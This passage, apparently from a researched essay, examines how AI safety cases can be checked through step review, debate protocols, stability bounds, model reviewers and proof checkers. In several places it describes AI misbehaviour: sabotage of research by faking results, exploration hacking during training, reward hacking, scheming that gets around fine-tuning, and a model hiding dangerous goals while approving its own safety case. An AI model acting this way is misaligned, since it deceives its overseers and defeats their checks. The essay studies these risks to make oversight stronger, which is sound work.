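Rebuttals help when the opponent knows which step is bad or can find out. In the Ought experiment, the people writing rebuttals sometimes couldn't show a flaw because the rules only let them quote the film review. With an obfuscated argument, the opponent can't identify a specific flaw even when there are no limits on what they can write. The best honest rebuttal to each step about a module is "there is roughly a 1% chance that this is wrong", and a dishonest opponent could write the same sentence about every step of a sound case.

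The opponent may also object to the argument as a whole. If many mathematicians have studied a proof for years, they would probably have found any error, so the absence of a known error is good evidence that the proof is correct. But the absence of a known factor in some range is not good evidence that the range contains none. A reviewer who judges only one step can't take this difference into account, and the expert may be unable to explain it. In physics, for example, an expert might distrust an argument because of a feeling, developed by solving many problems, that its approach makes things messy.

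A coordinator could test how well the opponent finds flaws by planting 20 known errors in a copy of the case. If the opponent finds 18 of them, a failure to find any in the real case is somewhat reassuring. That failure is very weak evidence if the opponent finds only two. The test would overstate the opponent's ability if the real flaws were harder to find than the planted ones, as they would be in an obfuscated argument.

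### Cross-examination

An author can also deliberately change a term's meaning between steps. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to their debate rules to prevent this. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no access to the later debate. The debater must either settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting itself, and the opponent can show any contradiction to the judge.

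Step review could use this method too. In Anthropic's argument about what its model can hide "when taking on complex tasks", the coordinator could show one copy of an AI author the step that establishes the claim and another copy the step that uses it. Each copy would have to say whether deceiving a test counts as a complex task. If their answers differed, the opponent could put both answers on the two sheets.

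The method assumes that the copies can't work out which answer would be convenient, and it needs an author who can be copied. For human debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement. A company could imitate this with a second member of the team that wrote the case. But cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the case about 100 modules can be false even if its author uses every word consistently.

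### How a debate differs from step review

Unlike a step reviewer, the judge in most debate experiments reads the whole exchange. Recursive debate is closer to step review because the debaters narrow the dispute to a single subclaim. But the judge then rules on only one step of the argument, and one of the debaters chooses that step.

Checking only one step saves a great deal of work. In the usual version, the opponent picks the subclaim that looks wrong. The method therefore relies on the opponent being able to find the flawed subclaim, which the opponent can't do when the argument is obfuscated.

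Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the debaters' jobs. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, only to be suitably unsure where it is. The two AI debaters are a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
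3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until a human judges the last one.

In the last round, Alice's reward is *a* × (*v* − *p*), where *p* is Bob's probability for the subclaim, *v* is 1 if the human finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise, and *a* is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, Alice is rewarded similarly if Bob's probability for a claim is inconsistent with his probabilities for its subclaims.

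In the example of the program, Bob can give 99% to each of the 100 modules and 0% to the claim that all of them are free of bugs. These figures are consistent if he believes that exactly one module has a bug. Suppose Alice picks a module at random and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the module is sound and loses 0.99 if it isn't, so on average she gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

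Alice can gain only if she knows more about where the bug is than Bob's figures reflect, so Bob can win without finding the bug.

### The stability condition

But if the program has no bugs, Alice gains only 0.01 whichever module she picks, even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compensate by increasing the available reward each round, but this works only if small errors about subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion.

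They call this condition stability and measure it with a number, ρ (rho). A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related. A lower ρ is better. The table applies the definition to four arguments, assuming 1% doubt about each subclaim.

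| How the subclaims support the conclusion | False subclaims needed to overturn it | ρ | Doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 subclaims, all necessary | 1 | 100 | at most 100% |
| A majority of 99 studies, of which 50 agree | 1 | 50 | at most 50% |
| A majority of 99 studies, of which 66 agree | 17 | about 4 | at most 4% |
| Two subclaims, either of which is enough | 2 | 1 | at most 1% |

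The top row is the sum-of-doubts rule again. A safety case in which every step is necessary is as unstable as an argument of its size can be. Splitting it into smaller stages doesn't help, because the effect multiplies across stages. If Alice divides 128 necessary claims in half seven times, ρ is only 2 at each stage, but the total is 2⁷, or 128. DeepMind's claim that its model lacks either stealth or situational awareness has the form in the bottom row, so that part of the case is very stable.

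### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and she splits her claims in a stable way, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after *d* rounds, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to roughly

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹,

even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if training brings both debaters close to equilibrium, where neither can gain much by changing strategy, Alice will be right on all but a small share of questions.

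An honest author's unstable argument loses in the same way as an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because their method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The product rule also penalizes some honest arguments, but here it is clear which ones.

Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so *q* has to stay small. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

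The guarantee is also an average over many questions, which limits its use for judging a single safety case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob can either dispute one of them or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case Alice loses immediately. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies agree when the majority actually disagrees, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. Bob has a 26% chance of picking one of those at random, so ten tries give him about a 95% chance. If she says that only 50 agree, a single false subclaim could overturn her conclusion, and Bob can object to that instead of checking all 50.

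If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false subclaim at the bottom, and about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance. With 99 subclaims under every claim, the bottom level alone would have about 970,000 to check. Li and colleagues also prove that if a method can only put questions to human judges and has no information about how they reach their answers, it can't find the flaw with far fewer than ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. So better debate rules of this kind aren't enough to rescue long honest arguments in which every step is necessary.

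Li and colleagues consider it natural to be suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements all being right. This seems sensible for safety cases. The author can often respond by adding a second safeguard or an independent test, which makes the case more stable. Where a part does depend on every detail, as a mathematical proof does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check it and debating only the less exact parts. A coordinator can use the same idea without a debate by working out from the claim tree how many steps would have to fail before the top claim lost its support.

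### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) shows how a developer might use such results. The sketch covers a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes all of several debates about whether it is sound.

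The case has four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. That many errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

For the fourth claim, the developer must show that serious sabotage would need considerably more bad actions than the agent takes before each reset. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 1% of them are bad, for example, sabotage would have to need considerably more than about ten. This claim fails in a high-stakes setting, where one or two bad actions could be enough.

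The second claim relies on a comparison with a process too large to run, in which the debaters write out every possible argument and counter-argument and simulated human judges rule on every branch. Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that this process would usually reach the truth. It closely resembles step review of an enormous claim tree, so the problems that step reviewers have with missing context and shifting definitions matter here too. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims without the judges noticing. Cross-examination would guard against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

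They acknowledge the other gaps and call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques". They left the evidence for stability blank. They also know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain successful strategies during training so that they aren't reinforced. If a model did this, it could look fully trained when it wasn't, and the first claim would be false. Human judges also make systematic errors, and a debater could learn to exploit any mistake that most people make.

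A step reviewer given the sheet on stability would see that it had no evidence and reject it. But a developer under pressure might fill the gap with something plausible, which would be much harder to judge.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

We found no recent experiment that gave a capable opponent deliberately obfuscated arguments and counted how often it exposed them. The closest is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters, one as prover and the other as estimator. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long, and larger models judged the final subclaims. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The estimator learned in every round and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could keep up with the prover's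 changes.

Guan and Hou report that debate consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They conclude that the right incentives don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the honest strategy. That is a good reason for caution about the first claim in the safety case sketch, but their experiment is a weaker test of the theorem. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. To reflect the stability condition, Guan and Hou took a majority vote over several checks of each final subclaim, which makes the final verdict more reliable but doesn't make the conclusion less sensitive to its subclaims.

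Experiments with simpler debates are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on maths problems with known answers, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. When a single model was trained without an opponent, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy soon peaked and then fell. According to the paper's summary, debate reduced this problem. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. When the first debater had an extra turn to answer the critic, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did without that turn.

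*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also found that longer debates made the judge harder to exploit. The researchers generated several answers and kept the most successful instead of training the models further. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%, according to the post. The tasks included programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. It made little difference whether the critic improved along with the author or stayed the same, so these tests don't support the hope that two debaters will push each other towards the truth.

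Researchers can check the answers to these tasks, and a good critic can often find the flaw in a wrong one. The judge's ability also matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. In one of the successful pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was the debater and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, was the judge. A person reviewing a safety case by a much more capable AI system would be at a far greater disadvantage than Opus 4.5 was.

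## AI models as step reviewers

A language model can also do the step reviewer's job, which removes many of the practical difficulties. Each request to a model can start with an empty context, so the coordinator can give each sheet to a separate copy that has not seen the neighbouring steps. The DeepMind case needed thirty-three people to get three human verdicts on each judgement step, while one model could give hundreds of verdicts on the same steps in a day.

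The coordinator can also make comparisons that are impossible with people. One copy of a model can judge the sheet with a rebuttal and another without it, whereas a person who has read the rebuttal can't forget it. A third copy can estimate how likely the conclusion is before it sees any premises. If the coordinator records the prompts and the developer keeps the same version of the model available, an outsider can repeat the whole review. However, the coordinator can't withhold what the model learned in training, which may include a published safety case.

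An early experiment at Anthropic suggests that withholding context reduces bias but lowers accuracy somewhat. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model answered 86.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it reasoned through each one in one go, and 81.8% when separate copies answered sub-questions without seeing the original question. When the researchers added misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the first method and 3.6 with the second. It fell by 16 points when the model split the question but kept everything in one context, so hiding the question, rather than splitting it, seems to have reduced the bias.

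### A Delphi panel of fifty copies

In the Delphi method, experts make independent estimates, read a summary of each other's answers, and revise. Barrett, Fox and colleagues replaced the experts with fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because they wanted other people to be able to reproduce the probabilities for a safety case. They found no earlier example of the approach.

They gave the copies forty roles between them, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, and set the model to produce unusually varied answers. The procedure was as follows:

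1. Each copy reads the scenario and gives a probability from 0% to 100%.
2. A program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the fifty answers.
3. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops. Otherwise every copy sees a summary of the answers and tries again, for at most five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average, in which copies that changed their answers less between rounds count for more.

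The last rule is questionable. The point of a Delphi exercise is for experts to change their minds when they read a good argument, but under this rule a copy that did so lost influence.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had appeared after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. This is a decent result because the human forecasts could draw on more than six months of extra news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 40% of the events occur, answering 40% every time gives perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone tell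 the events apart. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about a cyberattack safety case were to hold up. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the doubts ranged from evaluators biasing tasks under pressure to serious attacks staying undisclosed. The panel gave 19% to the eighth doubt, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. That figure may be sensible, but it is awkward to rely on a model's estimate of whether models scheme.

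Barrett, Fox and colleagues see the small spread within the panel, 4 to 7 points for each doubt, as a sign of consistency. We find this less convincing because all fifty experts were the same model, they could read each other's answers, and the procedure stopped once the spread was small. The seven similar estimates could also mean that the panel barely distinguished between the doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think adding human experts would improve the method considerably.

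### Finding the wrong step

Mathematics provides better evidence of how well models judge steps, because experts can usually establish which steps are wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps.

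The table shows four of the models, in per cent. We calculated the rates in the first two columns from two different averages of them that Pandit and colleagues report. For GPT-5, the averages don't show which rate is which, so we assumed that it accepted right steps more reliably than it caught wrong ones, as the other three did. The last two columns show how well the models identified the first error, with equal weight on solutions that had no error.

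| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | First error, asked directly | First error, after grading every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 79 | 71 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 | 52 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 44 | 53 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 | 52 | 52 |

Weak models failed by accepting nearly every step. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps but also 86% of incorrect ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a step is correct by only about 1.1. GPT-5 accepted 94% of correct steps and 21% of incorrect ones, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. But if GPT-5 also rejected 6% of valid steps in a safety case, and its errors were independent, it would accept every step of a sound fourteen-step case only about 42% of the time.

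The three stronger models in the table were better at finding the first error when they had to grade every step. This is encouraging for step review, although several weaker models scored lower with this method on the measure that penalises lopsided performance.

These models read the whole solution, so they weren't step reviewers in the strict sense. The graders also marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, whereas a step reviewer who takes the premises as given should call such a step valid. Still, the models' errors seem similar to ones a safety case reviewer could make. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that something held in general but proved it only for a single input, and a model called Seed-OSS-36B accepted this without comment. A careless reviewer might similarly accept a claim about deployment on the basis of one test.

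More recent models still make many mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested GPT-5.4 on proofs of 350 competition problems. For 253 of them (72%), it either found the exact first error or correctly reported that there was none. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few errors of reasoning and structure in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors in other proofs. So a developer can't assume that a model that is good at writing a certain kind of argument is equally good at reviewing it.

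The term "first error" is also imprecise. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, reports that the location of an error can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct and the flawed answer. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become visible only when a later step relies on it.

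Suppose a policy says that staff read the logs every Friday, and the author infers that "staff review the model's actions". One reviewer might accept this step, while the next rejects the inference that the model can't delete the logs unnoticed. The author then spends a week repairing the second step when the first needed clearer wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore check each step twice, once against what comes before it and once to see whether it can support what follows. A coordinator could have a second copy of the model do the second check without showing it the rest of the case.

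### Does splitting the text help?

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published equivalent to step review by models. A model rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary language. The model then judges each module separately. When judging a module, it sees the conclusions of any others that the module relies on and assumes they are correct. In another call, the model reads all the objections, separates serious errors from quibbles, and decides whether the proof passes.

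In one example, an earlier result was that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 3 and −5. The model caught the mistake because the module's context included the exact earlier result.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the whole proof at once. They ran each method up to eight times and counted an error as found if any run reported it. On the Hard2Verify solutions, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, the modular method found significantly more of the 109 known errors and again raised fewer false alarms. It seems to help most with long documents,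 probably because models get worse at a task as they have to read more text. This is the best evidence we have found that splitting an argument can improve a model's review of it. But it is much easier to include the necessary context in a mathematical step than in a step about a company's security.

Results from automated fact-checking are more mixed. A typical system splits a text into small claims, searches for evidence about each, and has a model label each claim as supported or not. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of splitting text, including their own, which uses a small model they trained. The scores below are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, averaged over six test settings.

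| Way of splitting | Claims per text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The systems that split texts the most and the least both did badly. FActScore produced trivial claims, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and each extra claim is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. DyDecomp left texts nearly whole, so the checker could miss a false claim among true ones. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, DyDecomp recognised 94% of the supported texts but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The trained model recognised 61% of the supported texts and 50% of the unsupported ones, which is more balanced but still close to guessing. The systems also used different underlying models, so the number of claims doesn't explain all of the difference.

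*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim helps when each smaller claim has its own evidence and the verdicts on the smaller claims are reliable. When researchers had evidence only for the claim as a whole, or the smaller verdicts were noisy, the benefit shrank and splitting sometimes did harm. A safety case that attaches one long test report to a whole branch would fail the first condition. The paper also found that when a model is unsure, answering "unverified" does less damage than committing to the wrong label, so model reviewers should have the same option as people to leave the question blank.

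### How often models make the same mistake

Fifty copies of one model aren't fifty independent reviewers, and models from different companies may not be independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

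Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. In the first dataset, Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 points. So a coordinator who replaces two mediocre reviewers with two of the best models available will get better verdicts, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

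*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a later and much smaller comparison, also found confident shared errors. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and on six of them all four were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually gave it consistently, so rerunning either would rarely have revealed the problem. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, and one comparison with only 12 such answers wasn't statistically significant.

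These figures don't translate directly to step review. Two reviewers who both wrongly call a step valid have necessarily given the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often both are wrong at once. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure:

shared failure = (cases where both are wrong in the same way) / (cases where at least one is wrong)

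Suppose two models each miss 20% of bad steps. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% and together they catch 96%. Of the bad steps that at least one model misses, both miss 4/36, or 11%. If both instead miss 12%, that share rises to 12/28, or 43%, and together they catch 88%. The second model still helps, but three times as many bad steps get past both as a coordinator who assumed independent errors would expect.

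Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one model may add very little. Pandit and colleagues did this with as many as 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, and its grading of steps hardly improved. Giving a single run more time to reason raised its score from 60 to 71. A coordinator with a fixed budget should therefore probably lengthen the reasoning before adding more votes. Barkallah and colleagues instead kept every objection from repeated runs, which found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

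### Searching safety cases for doubts

A model can also write the rebuttals by searching a safety case for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes itself as the first evaluation of how well language models do this. It uses the model to suggest doubts for a safety analyst to consider and refine. Several other groups have since tried similar approaches.

It is harder to tell whether the suggestions are any good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed defeaters written by a model and agreed little about their quality. The paper proposes an automated scoring method and tests it on safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The automated scores were more consistent than the experts' ratings, but when experts disagree about which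 doubts are serious, consistent scores aren't necessarily correct.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters found in a search of twenty years of research into seven broad categories. One category contains the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had listed. Others cover changes in a system's surroundings and weaknesses in its evidence. For example, if a drone's safety case says the battery has enough charge for the flight, one defeater is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated. A coordinator could already use this taxonomy by giving each category to a separate copy of a model and asking only for doubts of that kind, so that the copies don't all raise the most obvious objection.

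The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments because so few are public. This scarcity also makes it hard to compare models with human reviewers. There is far less evidence than for mathematics, and it doesn't establish whether models find the serious doubts that experienced reviewers miss. The DeepMind case would make a good test, since the outside team's findings could serve as a partial answer key. The test would need a model trained before that team published its review, because a later model might repeat findings from its training data. Experts would also need to judge any new doubts the model raised, because a doubt that six people overlooked could still be correct.

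### What a proof checker can settle

Some steps can be checked without an opinion from a human or AI reviewer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, a widely used one, can easily check the top step of the DeepMind case.

Proof checkers can also take over calculations, such as the probability that a faulty monitor catches 300 attempts in a row, and can prove that software meets a precise specification. In the DeepMind case, they could handle the three or so steps that are pure logic. The author could turn the other steps into pure logic only by adding premises that contain the judgements those steps rely on.

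Someone also has to translate the English into symbols. If the translator gives DeepMind's "basic" and "sufficient" awareness separate symbols, the proof fails until the author adds a premise that any model with basic awareness also has sufficient awareness. The failure would be useful because it would expose a premise the author hadn't stated.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to deal with translation errors in FaithSieve. The system splits a proof into small inferences, translates suspicious ones into Lean, and uses Lean's verdict only when the translation seems faithful. Its score for faithfulness is

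√(premises preserved × conclusion preserved) × overall match

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. A translation that keeps the conclusion but only half the content of the premises scores at most √0.5, or about 0.71. With this system, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer for 285 of the 350 competition proofs, up from 253, and for 169 of 200 university-level proofs, up from 150. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from splitting the proofs. A language model assigns the faithfulness scores, so the method still depends on a model's judgement.

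Another way to catch a bad translation is to make two and check whether they agree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write formal specifications for programming tasks and compared pairs in which both were wrong. On one set of tasks, 25% of these pairs had the same wrong meaning when both specifications were in the same formal language, and 22% did when they were in different ones. On another set, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Using two languages helps, but two translations that agree can still both be wrong.

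Even a perfect translation into Lean can't show that a premise describes the real system. Suppose the premise is that a monitor reads every message the model sends. Lean can check what follows from this, but not whether an engineer has switched the monitor off. Similarly, a proof about a program's source code doesn't show that the company is running that version. Someone has to check both by inspecting the servers and the records.

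### When the developer's model reviews the developer's case

A company would naturally use its own best model as a reviewer, because the model is already available and confidential material can stay inside the company. Training may have made the model favour the company, but even a model without that bias can be too lenient. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge models overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Similarly, if a company's model helps write a safety case and a related model reviews it, the reviewer could miss an error because both models share the same misconception.

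Evidence on models that check their own work is mixed. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini also missed errors most often in its own solutions. But GPT-5 missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions too, so those errors may just have been subtle. All three models tested were generally better at grading their own steps than at getting them right.

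The conflict of interest is most serious when the safety case is about the reviewing model itself. If the model is trying to conceal dangerous goals, it has a reason to approve an argument that it has no such goals. An honest model's approval therefore adds little evidence, because a dishonest model would also approve.

A developer can also run a draft past a model hundreds of times, which it couldn't do with a human reviewer, and change the wording until every sheet passes. By then, passing mostly shows that the author found wording the model accepts. An outside coordinator should therefore choose the models, keep the prompts private until the case is final, and fix the number of runs in advance. Using another company's model gives limited protection if it makes similar errors, and a rival company may have commercial reasons to be harsh or lenient. For confidential material, the coordinator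 could run an open model on the developer's own computers, though it may be a weaker reviewer.

### First filter or independent witness?

The best argument for using models as a first filter is that their objections are inexpensive to produce and often easy to check. If a model with the rates we worked out for GPT-5 reviews a fourteen-step case with one bad step, it has about a 79% chance of flagging the bad step and will flag fewer than one valid step on average. A person can read those objections in an hour and send the case back to its author before anyone pays for a full human review. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy for this to work, because the person can check whether each objection identifies a real gap. The rates for safety cases may well be worse than for mathematics, but even a model that caught a third of the bad steps would save reviewers some time.

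This argument doesn't justify letting people skip the steps that the model accepts. At the same rates, about one bad step in five would then go through without any human reading it. Human reviewers may also check a step less carefully if they know that a model has approved it, so the coordinator should hide the model's verdict until they have recorded their own.

The strongest objection to treating agreement between models as independent support for a step is that they can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the step is valid. Models learn from much of the same text, and they all read the same sheet. If the sheet doesn't mention that the company will retrain its model in the third month, ten reviewer models from ten companies can all reasonably approve the step. Adding more models soon stops helping, as it does with people whose errors are correlated. The best models seem to share more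 of their errors, so this problem won't necessarily go away as models improve.

We would therefore treat a unanimous panel of models as roughly one reviewer unless the coordinator has measured how independent the models are. To measure this, the coordinator could plant errors in several old safety cases, give the same sheets to all the models and a few people, and count the errors that both members of each pair of reviewers missed. If a model and a security engineer rarely miss the same errors, pairing the model with the engineer is more useful than pairing it with a second model, even one more accurate than the engineer.
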